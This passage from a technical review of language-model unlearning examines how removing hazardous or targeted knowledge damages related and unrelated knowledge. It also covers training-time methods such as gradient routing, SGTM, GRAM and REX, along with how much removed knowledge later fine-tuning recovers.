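
Here $\mathrm{PPL}_f$ is the perplexity on the forget set and $\mathrm{PPL}_e$ is the perplexity on another set of passages. A $\rho$ of 0 means that unlearning does not harm performance on the other passages, and a $\rho$ of 1 means that it harms performance on them as much as on the forget set. The averages for gradient ascent on Llama give a $\rho$ of about 0.8 for passages on the same topic and 0.5 for passages on other topics.

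The forecasts use 80 features of the texts, such as their length, the variety of their vocabulary and, most usefully, the distance between the two sets. The distances come from a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns sentences into vectors so that their meanings can be compared. The forecasts don't require access to the model's gradients, but the forecasting program must first learn from many unlearning runs.

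When Su and colleagues left out each of nine topics in turn, the best of three forecasting programs explained between 53 and 87 per cent of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the model and the unlearning method. On a tenth, held-back topic, the range was 58 to 89 per cent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from whichever program did best in that case.

A developer choosing between forget sets mainly needs to rank them by risk. The paper reports rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, between 0.86 and 0.90 for UNDIAL, and at least 0.51 for NPO. But a control experiment on Llama, supposedly with the same procedure, gave only 0.54 to 0.59. Using only the distance between the two sets gave 0.35 to 0.60. These rankings are good enough to decide which combinations to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

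### Distance inside the model

Xu and colleagues measured how close retained examples were to the forget set in the model's own representations. A sentence encoder instead measures similarity in meaning, which may differ from closeness within the model. Performance fell more on retained examples closer to the forget set, but the study measured performance by overlap in wording with the original answer, so a correct answer in new words also counted as a loss.

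They used this to decide how often training should show each retained example. The nearest examples get extra weight, according to the formula

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{n}\Big)$$

where the nearest example has rank 1, $n$ is the number of examples that get extra weight, and $\beta$ sets how much. With $\beta = 4$ and $n = 200$, the model would see the 100th nearest example three times as often as a distant one. The developer needs to measure the distances only once, since their order hardly changed during training.

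Xu and colleagues tested this with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The new sampling raised the neighbour score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one and from 65.3 to 71.1 with the other, and changed the forget score by no more than half a point. Knowing which examples are most exposed clearly helps, but the original model scored 87.6, so the new sampling undid only about a quarter of the loss.

### Entities with no obvious connection

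Unlearning can also damage knowledge that seems unrelated to the forget set. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues looked for pairs of entities whose representations nearly coincide in at least one layer of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B. They whitened the representations first, as Hu, Cao and colleagues did with keys. They then removed one entity from each pair with gradient ascent or NPO, and asked the model what the other entity was, what category it belonged to and what people associate with it. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

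The average losses over 12 combinations of model, method and subject area were as follows:

| Entities tested | Loss after removing overlapping entities | Loss after removing equally many random entities |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested, but overlapping | 0.331 | 0.052 |
| Unrelated controls | 0.082 | 0.027 |

After one such removal, Llama's description of Nintendo broke down into repetitions of the word "known". More often, the damaged models gave fluent answers about something else, which a user might not notice.

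The random removals are an imperfect comparison, because Li and colleagues matched them for the number of entities but not for how much the model forgot. Removing overlapping entities did three times as much harm to the unrelated controls as the random removals did, so the unlearning may have been stronger. Stronger unlearning can't explain the whole difference, since the harm to the overlapping entities was six times as large.

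It is less clear how unrelated the pairs were. Their names shared few letter sequences, with an average overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their similarity in meaning averaged 0.66, measured with the same sentence encoder that Su and colleagues used. Without a figure for random pairs, it's hard to tell whether 0.66 is high. Li and colleagues selected only pairs with an internal overlap of at least 0.9, so the average of 0.99 isn't a finding in itself.

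Distance inside the model could explain both this result and that of Xu and colleagues. If two entities are close together in the model, removing one would probably harm the other, even if they are far apart in subject and spelling. Some of the damage that Su and colleagues found in distant topics could come from such pairs, which their encoder might well have missed.

But nobody has yet shown that one measure of distance predicts both. Xu and colleagues measured how far each example lies from the forget set, while Li and colleagues took the highest similarity between two entities in any layer. For 30 of the pairs in Llama, the similarity was almost perfect when the input was only the names. When the names appeared in questions, it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. A developer who measured distance using questions might therefore have overlooked many of these pairs.

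Distance also doesn't explain why entities that nobody had asked to remove lost slightly more on average (0.33) than the requested ones (0.29), which are by definition closest to the request. One possible reason is that several removed entities can overlap with the same unrequested entity. In one test on Llama, the loss for unrequested entities grew from 0.12 when the researchers removed one overlapping entity for each to 0.42 when they removed sixteen. This is consistent with the disturbances adding up, as they can with repeated edits.

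Repairing the damage involves the same trade-off. In Llama, Li and colleagues raised the average score of the damaged entities from 0.42 to 0.78, close to the original 0.84. But the score of the entities the model was supposed to forget also rose, from 0.40 to 0.56.

### When the loss is part of the removal

The gene for sickle-cell disease is common in parts of Africa because people who carry one copy have some protection against malaria. A model that has completely unlearned malaria can't explain this, whatever the unlearning method, because the explanation is itself knowledge about malaria. By contrast, losing the fact that hydroxychloroquine treats lupus is collateral damage, because a person could know that fact without knowing anything about malaria.

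Dolgova and Stich define collateral damage by comparing the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. Knowledge that both models lack counts as properly removed, while knowledge that only the unlearned model has lost counts as collateral damage. *DUSK* (2025) applies a similar rule to deleting documents, where the model should lose the facts found only in the deleted document and keep those that other documents also contain.

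Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the targeted data works well for documents but less well for dangerous abilities, which Barez and colleagues warn a model might work out again from ordinary science. To prevent that, developers have to remove some knowledge that the retrained model would keep, so they can no longer use the comparison to decide which losses to accept.

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) test a hard case, in which the harmful and harmless material use the same concepts. Their benchmark contains 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. They trained four models on both halves of each pair, then tried to remove the harmful half with four methods. With gradient ascent and training on the harmless half, the models' answers to harmless questions became much worse. Their overlap with the reference answers fell from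 about 0.7 to about 0.1, below the 0.18 to 0.39 measured before the models were trained on the pairs.

Much of this loss can't be a necessary part of removal. Kale and Harris also trained two models on the harmless half alone, and these separated harmless from harmful uses much better than the unlearned models did. The comparison is imperfect because both models had already learned about most of these concepts in their original training. How well the unlearned models separated the two uses depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method, which suggests that some concepts are more entangled than others.

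### Questions that mix the two

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) starts with the question of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. This question involves both knowledge to be forgotten and knowledge to be retained, because Botox is botulinum toxin, which could serve as a biological weapon but is also an ordinary medicine. The paper's main test instead joins two separate questions, one from the forget set and one from the retain set, such as a question about cloning part of a norovirus followed by "What is Euler's theorem?"

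They scored each model by how much of the original model's answer to the retained question it still gave. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Forget set | Method | Retained question alone | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
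| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Combining the questions cut the scores to between a half and a quarter of their previous level. The results table doesn't give a combined-question score for the original model, which might also give a shorter or different answer when asked two questions at once. Some of the drop may therefore not be due to unlearning.

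Euler's theorem involves no virology, so removing virology can't require losing it. BLUR therefore reveals a side effect: text about the forgotten topic worsens the model's answer to whatever question follows. It doesn't measure how much loss is unavoidable. Questions like the one about Botox might, but they have no agreed right answer. Hu, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how an ideal unlearned model should behave, because one that matched a retrained model might invent answers, while one that said "I don't know" might reveal what its developers had removed.

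The side effect also varies with the method. In another test, Hu, Kale and colleagues replaced wrong answers in MMLU questions with terms from the hazardous texts. This made little difference to the accuracy of models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61 to 50 per cent. A single hazardous term in an ordinary question may be enough to trigger RMU's noise.

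### How much better targeting can save

If some of the loss comes from how a method removes knowledge, a better method should avoid that part. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the direction in which RMU pushes the stream. On hazardous text, their method, RA², instead pulls the stream towards nearby states that ordinary text produces, which the later layers can still use. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Zephyr 7B answered correctly. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

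| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

The original model answered ordinary questions almost as well after a hazardous question as without one, a comparison that BLUR lacks. RMU lost nearly all of its ability to answer ordinary questions after a hazardous one. It could identify chlorophyll as what makes plants green, but not after a preface about biosecurity. RA² avoided about half of this loss while forgetting almost as much hazardous knowledge. When Ling and colleagues reversed the direction of the push, the model still forgot the hazardous biology and kept its MMLU score, but its score on ordinary questions after a hazardous one fell to 24 per cent, which shows that where the stream ends up matters. In Qwen3 8B, however, RA² avoided only about a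 fifth of RMU's loss.

Ronchetti (2026) is more optimistic in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. Like AlphaEdit, the method confines changes to directions that protected material hardly uses, but it finds these directions with harmless questions that closely match the harmful ones. In the late attention layers that Ronchetti edited, 8 per cent of the dimensions captured 95 per cent of the activity on the harmless questions, leaving most dimensions available for changes. In tests on small models, accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 99.6 per cent or higher.

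The forgetting was often slight, though. One version of the method lowered the score on hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, and from 38.4 to 31.5 in another model. When so little is forgotten, it isn't surprising that harmless knowledge survives. A second version did better on Qwen3.5 4B, where the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 17.9 to 1.5 per cent. But when the prompt began with a worked harmless example, the model answered 15.8 per cent of harmful requests, so it had kept much of the ability. The method also has the same weakness as a retain set, because it protects only the directions that the chosen harmless questions use.

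A method can also spare related knowledge by removing too little. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts arranged in a hierarchy from broad concepts to details. Unlearning mostly failed to change connected facts that should have changed, while editing with AlphaEdit tended to change too many. Their kind of unlearning replaces old facts with new ones, so it may be gentler than gradient ascent. But in the malaria example, a model that can still explain why the sickle-cell gene is common hasn't really forgotten malaria.

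The model also limits what any method can achieve. LACUNA stored the records to forget and the records to keep in separate weights, and a simple method given those locations did little harm. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with two unlearning methods, the least entangled of six small models lost roughly a quarter as much retained knowledge as the most entangled one at the same level of forgetting.

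## Training a model so that knowledge can be removed cleanly

Unlearning starts with a model that has already mixed the unwanted knowledge with everything else. A developer who knows before training which topic will need to be removed can prevent some of this mixing. They can filter the topic out of the training data, or train on it but confine what the model learns from it to a reserved set of weights, then delete those weights. Boglioni and colleagues used the same kind of restriction to plant their invented records.

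### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second approach. In ordinary training, each text passes forward through the network, and the error then passes backward as gradients that determine how each weight changes. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged but blocks or weakens some of the gradients, depending on the text. The whole network still processes a text about viruses, but only the reserved part learns from it.

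Their first language experiment used a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories. They aimed to remove the model's knowledge of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the collection. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On chosen words in the forest stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so most of the learning went into the extra ones. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage from the deletion. When some forest stories were unlabelled, this method removed more forest knowledge than filtering out the labelled ones did, though it also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep. When all the forest stories were labelled, filtering made the knowledge hardest to restore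 by retraining.

In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had been using them for much more than virology. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two example documents. The loss ended 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above on ordinary text. Retraining therefore reversed most of the damage, but the damage that remained was mainly to virology.

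### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In each layer of their largest model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons for the topic. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | Reserved weights during the forward pass | Weights that training changes |
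|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

If $\theta_F$ stands for the reserved weights, $\theta_R$ for the rest and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a simple training step is

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F}L, \qquad \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\,m\,\nabla_{\theta_R}L$$

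where $m$ is 0 for text labelled as the topic and 1 for everything else. Text labelled as something else doesn't change $\theta_F$ either, because weights that are switched off get no gradient. After training, the developer sets $\theta_F$ to zero.

Switching off the reserved weights while training on some of the other text addresses the problem in the virology experiment. The model learns to work without those weights, so deleting them later should do less general harm.

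The other improvement is in where the gradients stop. The original method blocked them at activations, such as the outputs of hidden neurons. This disrupted training because it also cut off the gradients passing through those neurons to earlier layers. It also left $W_2$ free to learn from the topic, because the gradient for $W_2$ doesn't pass backward through the hidden neurons. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the protected weights, including those in $W_2$.

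### Absorption

Labels are never complete, and training on an unlabelled text about the topic can change every weight, including those outside the reserved set. Even so, with gradient routing, some of what the model learns from unlabelled texts is stored in the reserved weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In a model with 303 million weights, researchers routed what the model learned for the token "California", and for no other token, into a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the routing didn't apply to them.

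The proposed explanation has three steps. Training on labelled text builds features in the reserved weights that are useful for the wider topic. These features also help the model predict unlabelled text on the topic, which reduces the error there. With less error to correct, training is less likely to build the same features in the other weights.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a prediction about viruses is the sum of a contribution $a$ from the reserved weights and $b$ from the others, and the correct total is 1. Suppose also that each training step raises a contribution in proportion to the remaining error, $1-a-b$. Labelled texts raise only $a$, while unlabelled ones raise both. If one virus text in five has no label, $b$ grows a fifth as fast as $a$, and learning stops at $a = 5/6$ and $b = 1/6$. Deleting the reserved weights then leaves a sixth of the knowledge.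 If virus texts are instead filtered out of the training data and the filter misses the same fifth, the whole prediction must come from $b$, which reaches 1 with enough training.

Absorption depends on the reserved weights being active when the model reads unlabelled text. If $a$ is absent, it can't reduce the error, so $b$ has to learn everything. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design in which separate modules handled the two kinds of text and only one was active at a time. As expected from the arithmetic, it failed unless every forest story had a label.

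Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled Spanish leaked into the weights they meant to keep, using a model with 64 million weights trained on English stories and their Spanish translations. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because the model trains as usual on any Spanish the filter misses.

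Leakage was also lower in larger models, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million weights. That range is too narrow to show what would happen in current models, which can be thousands of times larger.

To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues turned off all the masking in a trained model and compared the gradients from Spanish and English text. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English. This fits the explanation, since the gradient for a neuron's column of $W_2$ is proportional to how strongly the neuron fires, and neurons that have specialised in Spanish fire more on Spanish text. But the other weights received only slightly weaker gradients from Spanish than from English, so the size of the gradients can't by itself explain why so little leaked. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients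 matters too.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens) and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own classifier labelled 3.7 per cent of the tokens as biology. They treated a random tenth of the remaining text as labelled and the rest as unlabelled.

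The experiments compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment, which often contain some biology. All the runs used the same amount of computation, so the filtered models were trained on more of the remaining text.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the table expresses them as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 per cent means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38 per cent less computation. A negative penalty means the model did better than an ordinary one.

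| Knowledge tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. An ordinary model would need only 1 per cent of its training to match the SGTM model on biology, compared with 5 per cent to match the model trained with the weak filter. SGTM also preserved more knowledge of adjacent subjects than the strict filter. The trends were similar when the target was military topics instead of biology.

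Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off, because its biology loss is higher than a filtered model's at any given loss on other knowledge. But a filtered model matches SGTM's loss on general knowledge only partway through training, and a developer would normally finish training it. The finished model with the weak filter has lower loss than SGTM on both general and adjacent knowledge, and its biology loss is nearly as high. Whether SGTM is worth using here depends on how much it matters to remove the last traces of biology knowledge. For dangerous knowledge it might matter a lot, and the researchers argue that large models may learn a good deal from the few texts that a filter misses.

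The 38 per cent penalty also shows that reserving weights in advance doesn't prevent damage to adjacent knowledge. Some of that loss is unavoidable when removing biology. The weak filter's penalty of only 7 per cent is a rough estimate of how much, but it is low because that model still learned some biology from the medical articles.

### Further training

Deleting weights after SGTM training removes knowledge more durably than unlearning does. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the biology loss of an ordinary model. An ordinary model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 50 steps. The model trained with the weak filter needed 325, and the models trained with the strict filter and with SGTM needed 350 each.

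Those 350 steps included about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the amount in the original training data, so the model was in effect being retrained on the subject. With RMU, 13 million tokens were enough.

SGTM's model was slightly worse in general, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers also ran the relearning test on partly trained filtered models that had the same loss on general knowledge as SGTM's model. In this comparison, SGTM's model took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was probably easier to recover.

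A user can still put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect a model trained with SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as a model trained on filtered data.

### Entanglement as a cause of damage

If training can keep two subjects apart, researchers can also use it to test whether entanglement makes unlearning more harmful. The evidence on nearby damage in the previous section is mostly correlational. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports another correlation, defining entanglement as the strength of a fact's links to other facts. The original model recalled more entangled facts better, but gradient ascent with a KL penalty reversed this relationship, so highly entangled facts were the least likely to survive. The facts in such comparisons may also differ in other ways, such as how often they appear in the training data.

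In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using the same division into biology, adjacent subjects and everything else. One model was trained ordinarily throughout, and the other five used SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their steps. The researchers used SGTM only to push the subjects apart. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards or give the unlearning methods any information about them.

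To check that it had, they took 1,024 passages on each subject, averaged the vectors that the last layer produced for each passage, and scaled the result to length 1. Each subject was then a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them. It is low when the clouds are compact and far apart.
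- Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar points are within a cloud and across clouds. With a similarity function $k$ that is high for nearby points, it is $\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$, where $x$ and $x'$ come from one cloud and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto many random lines. On each line it sorts the two sets of points, pairs them in order and averages the squared gaps.

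On all three measures, more SGTM separated biology further from the other subjects. The biggest change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models fell into two groups. The adjacent subjects and everything else, which SGTM had treated alike, also separated from each other, but only a quarter to a third as much. Absorption may explain this smaller separation, because articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology.

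The researchers then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularisation and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent resembles ordinary gradient ascent with a retain term, but pushes hardest on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their original values. The researchers tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting, and compared the models at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4 nats, meaning that the typical probability of the right next token had fallen by a third.

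| Method | Retained knowledge: loss in the most entangled model relative to the most separated ones | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much | Same order, small differences |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

The result for weighted gradient ascent is the most convincing, because the six models split into the same two groups as before on both retained knowledge and the adjacent subjects. Those subjects were not in the retain set, so separation protected knowledge that the unlearning objective did not cover. With weight divergence regularisation, the differences were within the margin of error. With RMU, the model with 20 per cent SGTM did about as well as the most separated ones, which doesn't fit the pattern. RMU also did so little damage to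 any of the models that a fourfold difference has little practical importance.

Earlier work could not rule out that some forget sets were harder to unlearn than others, or that differences in method explained the results. This design rules out both, because every model had the same forget set and the method was the same within each comparison. But SGTM changes more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge.

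It also concentrates biology in a few weights. Those weights probably receive the strongest gradients from biology text, so gradient ascent would tend to change them most, with little effect on other subjects. The advantage could therefore come from the location of the knowledge rather than the distance between representations. Studies that gave unlearning methods the location of the knowledge found little benefit, but in their models other knowledge was less thoroughly excluded from those locations.

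The models also differed in how much biology they had learned. Shilov and colleagues found that before any deletion, a model trained with full SGTM was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15 per cent of the way through its training. The most separated models therefore had less biology to lose, so a rise of 0.4 nats may not mean the same amount of forgetting for them as for the others. Comparing models that started with equal biology scores would help settle this, as would training several models at each level of SGTM, since the five runs per setting repeated only the unlearning.

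Even with these doubts, this is the best evidence so far that a model's structure affects how much harm unlearning does. It is weaker evidence that the cause is representational entanglement rather than something else SGTM changed.

### Filtering with better labels, and larger models

Filtering has also improved. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data while trying to keep biology. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a news report could lose its sentence about a disease and keep the rest. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. In the largest, whole-document filtering reduced medical knowledge to the level an ordinary model would reach with about a thirtieth of the computation. Replacing the medical tokens with a blank marker reduced it to the level an ordinary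 model would reach with less than one seven-thousandth. At the same level of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more biology than whole-document filtering.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Filtering is sensitive to wrong labels, but Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if it errs on the side of removing too much and the developer can train the model for longer. This also removes useful text. Shilov and colleagues cite a biology filter that caught 98 per cent of the hazardous text, but most of what it removed was harmless.

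GRAM, the successor to SGTM, has reached a similar scale. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small separate module to each MLP for every sensitive topic. They used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million weights. A developer can switch each module on or off after training, so one model can serve a vaccine laboratory with virology on and the public with it off. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

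With complete labels, GRAM performed nearly as well as data filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. The same was true of a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds each topic in a LoRA correction. If the labels are good, there may be little reason to route gradients.

GRAM's advantage appeared when half of the training data had no labels. On the topics that were meant to be missing, the filtered model and the model with LoRA corrections both did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training. The GRAM model did only as well as an ordinary model at 60 per cent, a difference that absorption would explain. Even 60 per cent is high, partly because a model can predict much of a virology paper with only a general command of English.

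These methods require the developer to choose the topics before an expensive training run, so there is no module for a danger that becomes apparent later. SGTM also makes it hard to have both a full version and a safe version of the same model, because the strictest masking leaves the full version poor at biology. When Shilov and colleagues relaxed the masking, the penalty on biology in the full version fell from 85 to 30 per cent, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99 to 88 per cent.

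It isn't known whether any of this works in the largest models. Anthropic, which took part in the GRAM research, has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the most capable ones. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

### Models that already exist

Two methods from October 2026 apply gradient routing to models that have already been trained. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds removable neurons to existing models with up to 32 billion weights. It uses them to capture unintended behaviors that the model learns in later training, not to remove what it already knows.

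Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move a model's existing hazardous knowledge into parts that can be deleted. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. REX copies the eight experts in each layer that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the original experts, while extra terms in the objective steer hazardous text towards the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and uses RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

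Deleting the copied experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its score on the WMDP biology questions only from 83 to 63 per cent, so much of the hazardous knowledge remained outside them. A similar deletion in Intern-S2 lowered the score from 79 to 64 per cent. Deleting the same number of original experts at random had almost no effect, so the copies did hold some of the knowledge.

Jin and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without any life sciences. The table shows the biology scores, in per cent:

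| Treatment | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| RMU only | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| REX, trained without the copied experts | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| REX, trained with the copied experts attached, then deleted again | 32.4 | 42.8 |

The last row is the paper's main result, but it applies only to a developer who still has the copied experts. The middle row corresponds to people who download the public model. There, further training returned the score almost exactly to its level before the RMU cleanup. The same happened in Intern-S2, but in a Gemma model the score stayed lower. This suggests that further training undid the cleanup but not the deletion. In a model that has already mixed its knowledge, REX seems to erase part of the hazardous material and suppress the rest.

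REX also did more harm to adjacent subjects than RMU alone did. In Intern-S2, accuracy on the biology and health questions in MMLU was 68 per cent after REX and 86 per cent after RMU, while accuracy on all other subjects differed by only 1 point. RMU left the ordinary biology in place, but after the same further training the RMU model's score on the hazardous questions returned to 81 per cent.
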